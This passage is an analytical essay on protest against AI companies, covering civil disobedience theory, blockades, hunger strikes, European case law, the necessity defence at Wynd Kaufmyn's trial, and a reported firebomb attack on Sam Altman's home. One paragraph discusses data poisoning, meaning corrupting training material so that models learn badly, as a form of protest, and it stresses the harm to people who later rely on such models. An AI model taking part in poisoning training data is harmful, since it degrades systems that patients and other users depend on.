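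Robin Celikates thinks other philosophers have put too much weight on communication. *Rethinking Civil Disobedience as a Practice of Contestation* (2016) describes civil disobedience as principled, collective and deliberately unlawful protest that aims to change laws, policies or institutions. It usually needs some confrontation, since authorities can easily ignore a purely symbolic act. Celikates allows some damage to property, such as breaking a door to occupy a building. For Celikates, "civil" mainly contrasts with "military", so protesters stop being civil if they treat their opponents as enemies to destroy.

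Candice Delmas, by contrast, keeps a fairly narrow meaning of "civil" in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) and argues that uncivil disobedience is sometimes justified too, even when it is coercive. Delmas thinks a definition that covers every radical act a philosopher approves of is unlikely to convince the public.

These positions imply different verdicts on people who block an AI company's door:

| | Is the blockade civil disobedience? | Why? |
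|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Only if it is mainly symbolic | It must be an appeal to the majority |
| Brownlee | Yes, unless force drowns out the message | It must communicate a sincere conviction |
| Celikates | Yes | It is principled, collective and meant to change policy |
| Delmas | Probably not if it is meant to coerce | It may be justified anyway |

The disagreement matters because, if people have a right to civil disobedience, they have it even when their cause is mistaken. Lai and Lim warn that if this right covered sabotage, people who wrongly believed solar panels harm the environment would have a right to destroy solar farms. Opponents of AI have a similar reason to define civil disobedience narrowly. If the right covered coercive blockades, people who think slow regulation causes deaths could claim it when they blocked the doors of an AI safety agency.

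Some opponents of AI also describe data poisoning as civil disobedience. Data poisoning means deliberately giving developers corrupted material so that their models learn badly. The label is doubtful. An artist who alters her own pictures before publishing them may break no law, and then she isn't disobeying anything. If the poisoning is illegal, it fails Rawls's test of openness, because it usually depends on the developer not noticing. Celikates doesn't require openness, so a principled, collective campaign might still qualify under his definition. Delmas could call it uncivil and ask whether it is justified.

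A serious problem with data poisoning is that people who poison a model can't control who later relies on it. A patient whose doctor uses the model could suffer more than the company does. An artist who only wants to protect her own pictures has a much better case than someone who wants models to fail for everybody.

### Should the people responsible pay?

In October 2019, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion put a ladder against a train at Canning Town station in east London during the morning rush. Two of them climbed onto the roof and unfolded a banner, and the commuters were furious. Lai and Lim think the commuters had a point, because people who take public transport are often among those least responsible for climate change. Their argument is roughly:

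1. Fighting an injustice usually imposes costs on somebody.
2. Fairness requires people who create the injustice, or who profit from it and do nothing about it, to bear more of those costs than other people.
3. Civil disobedience often burdens whoever happens to be nearby, whereas some uncivil disobedience burdens only the people responsible.
4. So, as far as fairness is concerned, some uncivil disobedience is better than civil disobedience.

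Lai and Lim prefer the approach of Frontline Action on Coal, an Australian group whose members locked themselves to drilling rigs and blocked coal trains. One of the mine's contractors sued five of them for A$375,000. The campaign was plainly expensive, but the costs fell on businesses involved in the mine. By the same reasoning, blocking Anthropic's door is fairer than blocking a bridge full of commuters, even if the protesters at the door want to stop work and those on the bridge only want to draw attention.

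They also suggest that a cost should count for less when it falls on someone responsible for the injustice. Suppose that blocking a bridge would cost commuters $50,000, while blocking an office would cost an AI company $80,000 and bystanders $5,000. If the company's losses count at half their value, the office blockade has a weighted cost of $45,000 and is the better choice. If the company has done nothing wrong, its losses count in full, and the office blockade is the worse choice at $85,000.

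AI protesters have to establish the company's responsibility before they can apply the discount. Lai and Lim can point out that many mining companies have long known about the damage they do. AI developers know about the danger too, but reasonable people still disagree about whether they wrong anyone by taking the risk. In the example, the office blockade is the better choice only if the company's losses count for less than about 56% of their value. Someone who is unsure whether the company is at fault can't easily say whether to discount its losses that much. And if the protesters are mistaken about the company's fault, targeting it so precisely makes the blockade more unfair, because nearly all the losses fall on people who did nothing to deserve them.

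Lai and Lim claim only that fairness is one reason for such acts, and that other reasons may outweigh it. They accept that uncivil protest can drive away sympathisers, but add that protest that annoys random commuters can do so too. Their argument is more useful for choosing between two disruptive protests than for deciding whether to disrupt anything.

### May people coerce those who dominate them?

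Guy Aitchison defends coercion more directly in *Domination and Disobedience* (2018). Rawls and many later writers treat disobedience as an appeal, which the majority can consider and reject. Aitchison thinks this leaves too little to people who live under power they can't effectively challenge. The argument, which draws on the same republican tradition as Pettit's, runs roughly like this:

1. People who dominate others can usually afford to ignore an appeal.
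2. Dominated people may use what power they have to make the powerful answer to them.
3. Sometimes their only effective power is to disrupt things, through strikes, occupations or blockades.

If Anthropic's seven founders can outvote every public investor and the public has no vote, a polite letter seems a weak way for the public to control the company. The argument would also explain why coercion seems acceptable in a strike, where workers try to make an employer negotiate rather than just tell it they are unhappy.

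But blockaders have power over other people too, and they don't have to answer for it either. An engineer who can't reach her desk had no say in the decision to blockade. The power to disrupt also doesn't belong mainly to people who are dominated. In early 2022, truck drivers and others who opposed Covid vaccine rules occupied the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks. They believed the government was dominating them, and they could make residents miserable because they had trucks. An AI company might have more disruptive power than any of its critics if hospitals and banks depended on its models.

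Aitchison could reply that temporary disruption is very different from lasting domination, and that protesters may use coercion only to open a decision to challenge, not to make the decision themselves. This is a good defence of people who block a door to demand public oversight, but a much weaker one of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. It also weakens as other ways of challenging the companies open up, and opponents of AI have already won some laws and many planning disputes.

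### A doorway and a lobby

At Anthropic, private security guards failed to persuade the people in the doorway to leave. Police arrived and arrested four people, including the Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, at about 2:30 p.m., roughly two and a half hours after the blockade began. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. Officers formed a wall in front of the door, but other protesters went on holding signs and walking around the building, so the police in effect treated only blocking the doorway as obstruction.

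The student occupation in Washington on 10 August lasted almost as long, and police arrested more people, but it was less obstructive. The students' banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and they do not seem to have tried to keep OpenAI's lobbyists from their desks, although a crowd in a lobby can easily get in people's way. Wilkins's headline describes protesters "storming" the office, but the article itself says the police stormed the lobby.

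| | Rally at Anthropic | Blockade at Anthropic | Occupation in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | Persuade the public and governments | Stop work and attract attention | Attract attention to lobbying |
| **In the open?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Who bore the burden** | Passers-by and police | People using the front doors, and police | People using the lobby, and police |
| **How long** | Part of a day | About two and a half hours | Two hours |
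| **Could the target carry on?** | Yes | Not through the front doors | Probably |

The blockade was a mild obstruction. Software engineers can often work from home, so shutting an office door for an afternoon delays them much less than it would delay factory workers. This makes the blockade easier to forgive but less likely to achieve what Thomas Sorgen wanted. She told reporters that the office was "a crime scene". Stopping a crime in progress would be easier to defend, but she would have to identify the crime.

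Wilkins reports that at least four people also rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq building in New York that day, and that police quickly arrested them. Nasdaq's trading is electronic, so blocking the door couldn't have stopped Anthropic's flotation. Their protest was therefore closer to a symbol than to real obstruction.

### Are hunger strikes pressure or appeal?

A hunger strike doesn't obstruct anyone, because people can enter the building and the company can keep working. But it may still be coercive, and people who share the strikers' fears have argued about this since 2025.

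That September, Reichstadter began to fast outside Anthropic's office and delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. He inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, state publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. He told Dazed magazine that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. According to Trazzi, a colleague passed his letter on to Hassabis. The London fast ended first, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. UnHerd reports that neither company responded.

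Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. According to Pho, 2 December was the tenth day of the fast. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several others sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Davis's request for comment.

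Callender named eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out. Four concern AI policy:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, explaining among other things why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being switched off.
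- Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement at home.

The other four conditions have little to do with persuading anyone. Callender would stop if other work became a better use of time, someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or Callender's health fell below preset limits.

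These conditions combine pressure and appeal. Callender asks Californians to telephone their governor's office, which is ordinary campaigning. But *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) also quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" to let the fast run past 40 days. That is an attempt to make refusal damage the company's reputation. Companies have no right to good press, though, and a newspaper that exposes a scandal puts similar pressure on them.

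A fast differs from a newspaper story because it puts the faster's own body at risk. "Do this or I will die" puts unfair pressure on a decent person and almost none on a callous one. Callender's health limits make this threat much weaker, because the plan is to stop before that point. They also make the fast more of an appeal, because Anthropic's leaders don't have to choose between their policy and someone's life. The size of the demand also matters. Anthropic could add a warning in a day, and Hassabis could have made a statement in a minute, but no company is likely to give up its whole business because one person isn't eating.

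Some AI safety advocates thought the 2025 fast was a mistake. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one commenter argued that the fast would mostly impress people who already agreed. The commenter also worried that attention would encourage others to harm themselves in the same way, and asked the moderators to intervene. Another replied that effective altruists were far too quick to decide that hunger strikes are useless. Elsewhere, critics objected that a fast casts a company's leaders as villains if they refuse. A defender answered that every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong.

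The worry about imitation deserves more weight than the worry about villains. A public fast can influence vulnerable people who have no health limits and nobody watching over them, and its organisers can't tell who those people are. There is also very little evidence that fasts influence AI companies, and two companies ignored the fasts in 2025. Fasting may do more to hold a group together than to influence companies. Thomas Sorgen, who blocked Anthropic's door in 2026, had sat with Reichstadter outside the company a year earlier, aged 71, and told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that she might begin her own fast.

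### Deliberate disruption in European law

PauseAI's branches in London, Berlin and Paris, unlike protesters in the United States, can rely on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects peaceful assembly. The leading Article 11 case on deliberate disruption is *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015).

In May 2003, Lithuanian farmers angry about low milk prices had permission to demonstrate in agreed places. They moved onto three major highways instead, parked tractors on them and blocked traffic for about 48 hours. They left once their negotiations with the government succeeded. A Lithuanian court later convicted five of them of public disorder offences and gave each a 60-day sentence, suspended for a year.

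A panel of the European Court of Human Rights first ruled in the farmers' favour, but the court's Grand Chamber unanimously reversed that decision. It held that Article 11 still applied to the farmers because they hadn't been violent, but that purposely blocking traffic to disrupt other people's lives isn't at the core of the freedom the article protects. The farmers had chosen to cause the disruption, rather than causing it as a side effect of a large crowd, and they had a lawful place to protest. The court said governments have more freedom to punish protesters who intentionally cause serious disruption beyond what a normal demonstration involves. The penalties still have to be proportionate, and the judges thought these were.

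The Grand Chamber also noted that the farmers blocked drivers who had nothing to do with milk prices, whereas protesters in some earlier cases had tried to stop the activity they opposed. People who block an AI company's door are more like those earlier protesters, so they would have a somewhat stronger case than the farmers. They could still easily lose, because the court had allowed governments to arrest people in some of those earlier cases too.

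Protesters who go inside may also have no legal right to be there. In *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a private company stopped campaigners from collecting signatures in a shopping centre it owned. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the campaigners because they had other ways to reach the public. A European version of the Washington occupation would probably face the same problem.

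National courts can be more generous. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court restored the acquittals of four people who lay down on a road to a London arms fair and blocked one side of it for about an hour and a half. The judges held that deliberately obstructing a road can be lawful, depending on how long the obstruction lasts, its purpose and its effect on other people. Parliament has since made it a crime in England and Wales for protesters to lock themselves to objects in a way that causes serious disruption.

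In the European cases, a protest's legal protection depends on the degree of obstruction. A march that delays traffic for an hour has strong protection, a short, well-targeted blockade has some, and a two-day tractor blockade of a motorway has very little.

### "Obstruction" as a political label

Politicians and businesspeople also use "obstruction", and words like it, for lawful opposition. In January 2025, Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, complained that "blockers" were using the courts "to frustrate growth", and promised to limit legal challenges to major infrastructure. That month his government also announced zones where it would speed up planning approval for AI data centres. In the United States, a leaked draft of President Trump's order against AI laws passed by elected state politicians was titled *Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy*.

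The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". That charge applies to a voter who supports a pause as well as to someone who chains a door shut. Delay may cost lives, as Bostrom argues, but a person who argues for a law and wins a vote hasn't murdered anyone, even if the law turns out to be bad.

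Someone who objects to a data centre at a planning meeting gives reasons to officials, who then decide. The objector can't stop the project if the officials disagree, so "obstruction" is the wrong word, and a harmful one if it encourages officials to treat critics as troublemakers. Wilkins reports that police have arrested a growing number of Americans over AI protests, some at town hall meetings, and links to the case of a high-school teacher who was arrested after clapping for an opponent of a data centre.

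Lawsuits are less straightforward, because even a failed case can delay construction. But some succeed for good reasons. In January 2026, after two campaign groups sued, the British government conceded that it had made a serious mistake in approving a data centre at Iver, west of London, and that the court should cancel the permission. The groups did obstruct the project, but the court had good reason to hear their case.

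Developers also go to court. When Saline Township in Michigan refused in September 2025 to rezone farmland for a data centre, the developer sued. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. If residents' lawsuits count as obstruction, so does this one. It is more accurate to say that residents and developers who sue are using a procedure that exists to settle such disputes.

Lawful opposition becomes obstruction when its only purpose is delay. For example, a group might know its legal arguments are hopeless but file one appeal after another until the developer runs out of money. In practice this prevents the project, whatever the judges think of the group's reasons. A company does the same when it sends a regulator masses of pointless paperwork to postpone a safety rule. One test is whether the objectors would drop their case if their complaint were resolved, for instance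 by moving noisy generators away from houses. Residents who only want quiet would probably accept, whereas people who want to stop AI altogether would look for another objection.

Campaigners can also blur the distinction. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* groups strikes, sit-ins, hacking and blockades as "direct action" against whoever causes the harm, although a sit-in may burden almost nobody and hacking may burden thousands. Calling all of these "protest" makes a blockade seem milder than it is. A company makes the opposite mistake if it calls a planning objection "obstruction". It also weakens its own complaint about blockades, because it can hardly tell people to use lawful methods and then condemn them for doing so.

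## How have courts treated the claim that blocking an AI company was necessary?

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, never denied obstructing OpenAI but argued that her blockade was necessary. The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no lawful alternative exists, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026, and according to Democracy Now!, she is probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development.

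### The chained doors and the trial

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. KQED reports that Guido Reichstadter told the crowd they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, and several protesters, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of them.

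OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot or unlawful assembly. Nobody has described the sit-in as a riot. She and two co-defendants, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, said they were going to trial to raise awareness of the danger.

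The defendants wanted Sam Altman to testify. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge threw out the subpoena in December at the request of Altman's lawyers. Kaufmyn still hoped to call him when her trial began, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). She had cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

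News reports name only one expert witness, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Kaufmyn said Russell's testimony made the guilty verdicts surprising, so the jurors evidently heard it. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge didn't let Russell discuss extinction in a separate federal trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The danger of AI was much less relevant to that dispute than to Kaufmyn's defence.

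The judge, Michael Begert, hadn't decided whether to let the jury consider necessity when the trial began, and public accounts don't establish whether he later did. The Israeli news site ynet, in *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), writes that the jury wasn't convinced that the fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that he let them consider it. But a judge can let jurors hear an expert and later refuse to instruct them on the defence, so the jury may never have had the chance to accept it.

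The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four charges. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Kaufmyn's sentence was 14 days in jail, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan expected her to serve seven days under California's rules on jail credit, beginning on 14 August.

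Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but news reports mention no appeal against the convictions and no verdict for either co-defendant. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He disappeared soon afterwards, and members of Stop AI said they hadn't seen him since. Reichstadter had left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes, though UnHerd reports that he kept ties with it. He went to jail that December, accused of breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI, and was free by the start of Kaufmyn's trial.

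Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", though she had told reporters beforehand that she was willing to accept the consequences. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, Khan (2026) spoke on behalf of a human rights group, condemning Kaufmyn's imprisonment and calling for the protection of peaceful protest.

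Jenkins's statement describes an obstruction and a trespass, but hardly a danger to the public. Khan's complaint also has a weakness, because the police had offered to let the protest continue a few feet away. The dispute was over the use of the chain and the protest's position on the doorstep, and Kaufmyn could have delivered the same message from the pavement.

### California's six requirements

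California judges explain necessity to jurors with a standard instruction, CALCRIM 3403. The defendant has to prove that all of the following are more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
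5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge doesn't have to give the instruction at all unless there is substantial evidence for every element.

California courts decide whether there was an emergency by looking for harm in the immediate future. In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". That is frighteningly soon, but it is a long time by the standards of a criminal court. She could answer that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before the disaster itself, but she would have to show that 22 February 2025 was close to that last chance. By Reichstadter's account, the group had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October, which makes the February blockade look like part of a campaign.

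The second requirement, that there was no legal alternative, is harder for Kaufmyn to meet because she could have protested legally on the pavement a few feet away. A protest there couldn't have stopped a company from building dangerous AI, but neither could locking an empty office on a Saturday. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning its attention to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That is a sensible plan, but a prosecutor would ask why she hadn't tried it instead of using a chain.

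The blockade created very little danger. A chained door could trap somebody in a fire, but the offices were closed, so few people can have been inside, and that risk is tiny compared with extinction. However, the instruction requires comparing the danger she created with the danger she avoided, and she avoided none if the blockade did not make extinction less likely.

Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she really fears extinction, but the fourth requirement is that she believed the blockade itself was necessary to prevent it. Reichstadter said the blockades "have gotten attention around the world", and someone could honestly believe that attention will lead to a law and that the law will save lives. That is a reasonable theory of politics, but it is very different from the hiker's belief that breaking into the cabin will keep him warm.

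Russell's testimony could help most with the fifth requirement. Jurors who heard a leading researcher describe the danger might well conclude that a reasonable person would be afraid, but they could still doubt that a reasonable person would use a padlock in response. Altman's testimony would have had the same limitation. Even if he had told the jury that his company might kill everyone, he wouldn't have shown that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative.

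Nobody has suggested that she helped to cause the emergency, so the sixth requirement is not a problem for her. But she had to meet all six, and on the public evidence the defence probably fails because she did not meet the second.

In another California case, Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, appealed against convictions over protests at farms in 2018 and 2019. Local News Matters, citing the group, reports that the appeals court reversed a felony conspiracy conviction and a trespass conviction, and declined to rule that the necessity defence can never cover animals. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris, stresses that the necessity defence failed.

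The two accounts are compatible. The court rejected the defendant's view of necessity, but thought he should have been able to tell the jury he had sincerely believed that necessity made his trespass legal. A law professor and a former prosecutor had advised him that his plan was lawful. An AI protester could seek similar advice before a blockade, but it would help only against charges that depend on intent. Kaufmyn's conviction would also make it harder to believe such advice in good faith.

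### Why federal courts refuse the defence

Kaufmyn would have had even less chance in a federal court. The leading case is *United States v. Schoon* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. About 30 people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed fake blood around it to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The judges ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, the breaking of a law that protesters don't object to. They gave three main reasons:

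- A policy that the government adopted lawfully can't count as a legal harm, so there is nothing to weigh against the protesters' crime.
- The protest doesn't prevent the harm by itself, because somebody else first has to decide to change the policy.
- Congress can always change the policy, so protesters always have a lawful alternative.

The first reason doesn't fit AI protest very well, because OpenAI's plans are a company's decisions and Congress has never voted to adopt them. The other two fit much better. A sit-in at an office works only if it changes somebody's mind, and lawmakers could restrict AI.

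A blockade could in principle be more direct than the protest in Tucson. If protesters stopped a training run that was about to produce a deadly model, they would be preventing the harm themselves. The Ninth Circuit contrasted indirect disobedience with breaking the law one opposes or preventing its execution in a particular case. Stopping a training run, unlike chaining the doors of a closed office, resembles preventing a law's execution.

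*Schoon* doesn't bind state courts, which decide what defences their own criminal law allows. A California judge may find its reasoning persuasive or ignore it. California's own exclusion is narrower. *People v. Garziano* (1991) denied the necessity defence to protesters who blocked an abortion clinic, because they were interfering with other people's constitutional rights. An AI company has no clear constitutional right to train a model, so this exclusion wouldn't obviously apply to Kaufmyn.

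### What happened to climate activists

Climate activists have used the necessity defence for longer, with mixed results. In October 2016, a group called the Valve Turners shut off oil pipelines in four American states. Courts in Washington, North Dakota and Montana initially refused to let them argue necessity, but Minnesota's courts allowed it, according to Common Dreams (2018).

The Washington case became the most important. At Ken Ward's trial in 2017, the judge barred all his evidence of necessity, including testimony from the climate writer Bill McKibben. An appeals court overturned Ward's conviction in *State v. Ward* (2019). Sightline (2019) explains that a judge may have to decide both whether the defendant can present evidence of necessity and whether that evidence is good enough for the jury to consider the defence. The appeals court ruled only on the first question, so Ward won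 the chance to argue necessity, but no court had decided that he was right.

Washington's version of the defence is also more generous than California's. It doesn't expressly require an emergency, and it covers a crime that the defendant reasonably believed was necessary to "avoid or minimize" a harm, so someone who shuts a pipeline for a few hours can argue that he reduced emissions a little.

In 2021, Washington's Supreme Court considered the case of George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked a railway in Spokane County to protest against coal and oil trains. A lower appeals court had ruled against him on the ground that protesters always have legal alternatives. The Supreme Court disagreed and let him raise the necessity defence because he had offered evidence that lawful methods had already failed. An AI protester in Washington would therefore want similar evidence, such as unanswered letters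 and failed petitions. This evidence would probably help in California too, but it wouldn't make a risk over several years count as an emergency.

Minnesota activists charged with shutting down a pipeline won the right to present a necessity defence by two votes to one, according to Legal Newsline's *Climate change activists charged with shutting down pipeline can present 'necessity defense'*. ThinkProgress' *Pipeline protesters cleared of charges but robbed of chance to present climate* reports that the judge barred several of their experts days before the trial, then acquitted them before they could argue necessity because the prosecution had failed to prove that they damaged the pipeline. One defendant, Annette Klapstein, was happy to avoid jail but disappointed not to make her case to the jury.

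Inside Climate News reports that an American jury first heard a climate necessity defence in Portland, Oregon, in 2020. Five members of Extinction Rebellion, including Ward, had filmed themselves planting a garden on the railway tracks of an oil terminal. The jurors couldn't agree on a verdict. Ward called their refusal to convict a vindication, according to Common Dreams (2020), but a divided jury sets no precedent and gives no reasons.

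These activists had an advantage over Kaufmyn because closing a valve or blocking a track stops some fuel from moving. They could also point to damage that climate change was already doing. Yet they too have failed to show that the danger was imminent. The Daily Climate's *Climate activists convicted in court despite urgency of climate change* describes a trial in Nanaimo, Canada, at which the judge accepted that climate change is an existential threat but not that it was an imminent danger of the kind the defence requires. A court could easily reach the same conclusion about AI, even if it believed Russell.

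### Juries and judges in Britain

English law has no broad necessity defence for protesters. The closest equivalent, duress of circumstances, generally requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Activists have had more success with the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which can excuse people who damage property to protect other property, or who believe that the owner would have consented.

In 2008, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had done £30,000 of damage at the Kingsnorth power station. In 2019, another jury acquitted Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and David Durant of spray-painting a London university, which had spent £7,000 on cleaning. Common Dreams (2019) reports that Hallam and Durant represented themselves and argued necessity under the Act.

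Judges have since narrowed these defences. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that evidence about climate change is irrelevant to whether a defendant believed the owner would consent. Two Just Stop Oil supporters who had sprayed orange paint on Oxford's Radcliffe Camera appeared in court in September 2026. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled out arguments based on proportionality and belief in consent before the trial, and suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. Both received suspended sentences.

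On 25 November 2026, a London jury cleared five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026) celebrates the result, but English juries don't give reasons, and the jurors may simply have doubted that there was an agreement.

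If Kaufmyn had chained the door in London, she probably couldn't have used the defence in the Criminal Damage Act, because chaining a door needn't damage it. The newer offence of locking on, which can cover attaching a chain to a door, allows a defence of "reasonable excuse". A court would probably consider how much disruption she caused and whether she could have protested elsewhere, so the offer to let her protest on the pavement would count against her there too.

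### Philosophy in the sentence

Motives that don't excuse a crime can still affect the punishment. Kimberley Brownlee discussed both questions in a report for the trial of two Canadian environmental activists, Howard Breen and Melanie Murray. In the *Expert Report* (Brownlee, 2023), she identifies three attitudes among judges:

- Civil disobedience is ordinary crime, and the philosophy is irrelevant.
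- It is worse than ordinary crime, because protesters claim a freedom to break laws that everyone else has to follow.
- It can be praiseworthy, especially when the cause is plainly just and needs defenders.

A judge's attitude can greatly affect protesters' sentences. In 2011, Judge Jonathan Teare sentenced 20 environmentalists whom a jury had convicted of planning to occupy the Ratcliffe power station in England. He called them "decent men and women" and spared 18 of them jail, giving them punishments from a conditional discharge to 90 hours of unpaid work. An appeals court later quashed the convictions because prosecutors had failed to disclose evidence from an undercover police officer. In Maine, Judge E. Allen Hunter praised civil disobedience when he sentenced two people for a 2003 sit-in against the Iraq War. Their sentences were much lighter than those of ten other protesters who hadn't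 contested the charges.

Brownlee rejects the second attitude because it ignores the cause. She argues that someone consistently committed to justice doesn't break the law for just any reason. This argument works well for Rosa Parks, but a judge who applied it to Kaufmyn would have to decide whether stopping AI development is just. A judge who thinks AI will save millions of lives might then increase Kaufmyn's sentence.

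Judges can avoid much of this problem by giving credit for how protesters behave. In a 2006 case about protests at a British airbase, Lord Hoffmann described a convention under which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, while the courts take their conscientious motives into account. Kaufmyn acted openly, hurt nobody and went to jail, so she has a good claim to leniency even from a judge who thinks her fears are absurd. Her refusal to move to the pavement makes it harder to argue that she showed restraint.

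Brownlee also draws on the legal scholar Jeremy Horder to propose an excuse based on the demands of conviction. On this view, it may be unfair to blame people for refusing to betray their deepest beliefs, particularly when they act openly and bear the risks. The beliefs don't have to be true, which makes the excuse easier to apply to AI protesters, but also to the vaccine protesters at Dodger Stadium.

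The Canadian court accepted only parts of six pages of the report as evidence. Those pages cover the history, definition and democratic value of civil disobedience, but don't include the report's discussions of necessity and conviction. The Nanaimo ruling on imminence appears to be from the same case. If so, the philosophical evidence helped the judge understand what the activists were doing but didn't prevent their conviction, and there is no public evidence that it reduced their sentences.

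### What a conviction proves

Stop AI had said that Kaufmyn's trial would be the first time a jury of "normal people" considered whether AI threatens humanity. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors thought it does. They could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted her because she could have moved to the pavement. If Begert didn't instruct them on necessity, they had no legal reason to decide how dangerous AI is.

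Courts also have good reasons to excuse less than morality does. Unless they decided whose fears were sound, a defence for people who block doors in good faith would also excuse the abortion clinic protesters, who believed they were saving lives. It can therefore be right for someone to break a law and also right for a court to convict her, so even someone who thinks Kaufmyn did the right thing could want judges to keep the necessity defence narrow.

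Khan reports that supporters call Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Parks was also convicted, and hardly anyone now takes this as evidence that she did wrong. But Parks disobeyed the segregation rule itself, and the injustice of that rule didn't depend on a forecast. Kaufmyn broke a trespass law that she may well support, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Brownlee thinks indirect disobedience like this can be justified when direct disobedience is impossible, as it is for opponents of AI, but would still require a just cause, a last resort and methods that go no further than necessary. The empty building and the offer of the pavement count against the blockade on the last two conditions, and would even if the jury had acquitted her.

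## Do these arguments ever extend to violence?

Chaining the doors of an empty office went further than Kaufmyn needed to go, but someone who shares her fears could object that it didn't go nearly far enough. Most people think you may use force, even deadly force, against a man who is about to kill a child. The objector could ask why, if an AI company might kill every child on Earth, its opponents should stop at peaceful protest.

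Only pacifists can consistently say that violence is never the answer. Many people admire Georg Elser, the German carpenter who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in 1939. Some arguments for protest also seem to support violence. Flanigan wants the response to a wrong to be adequate to it, and even a tiny chance of saving eight billion people can appear to outweigh any harm. So opponents of violence need to explain why attacking an AI developer is different from attacking Hitler.

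### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

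The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for explosives and up to 10 for an unregistered firearm. California has charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, and he could face 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

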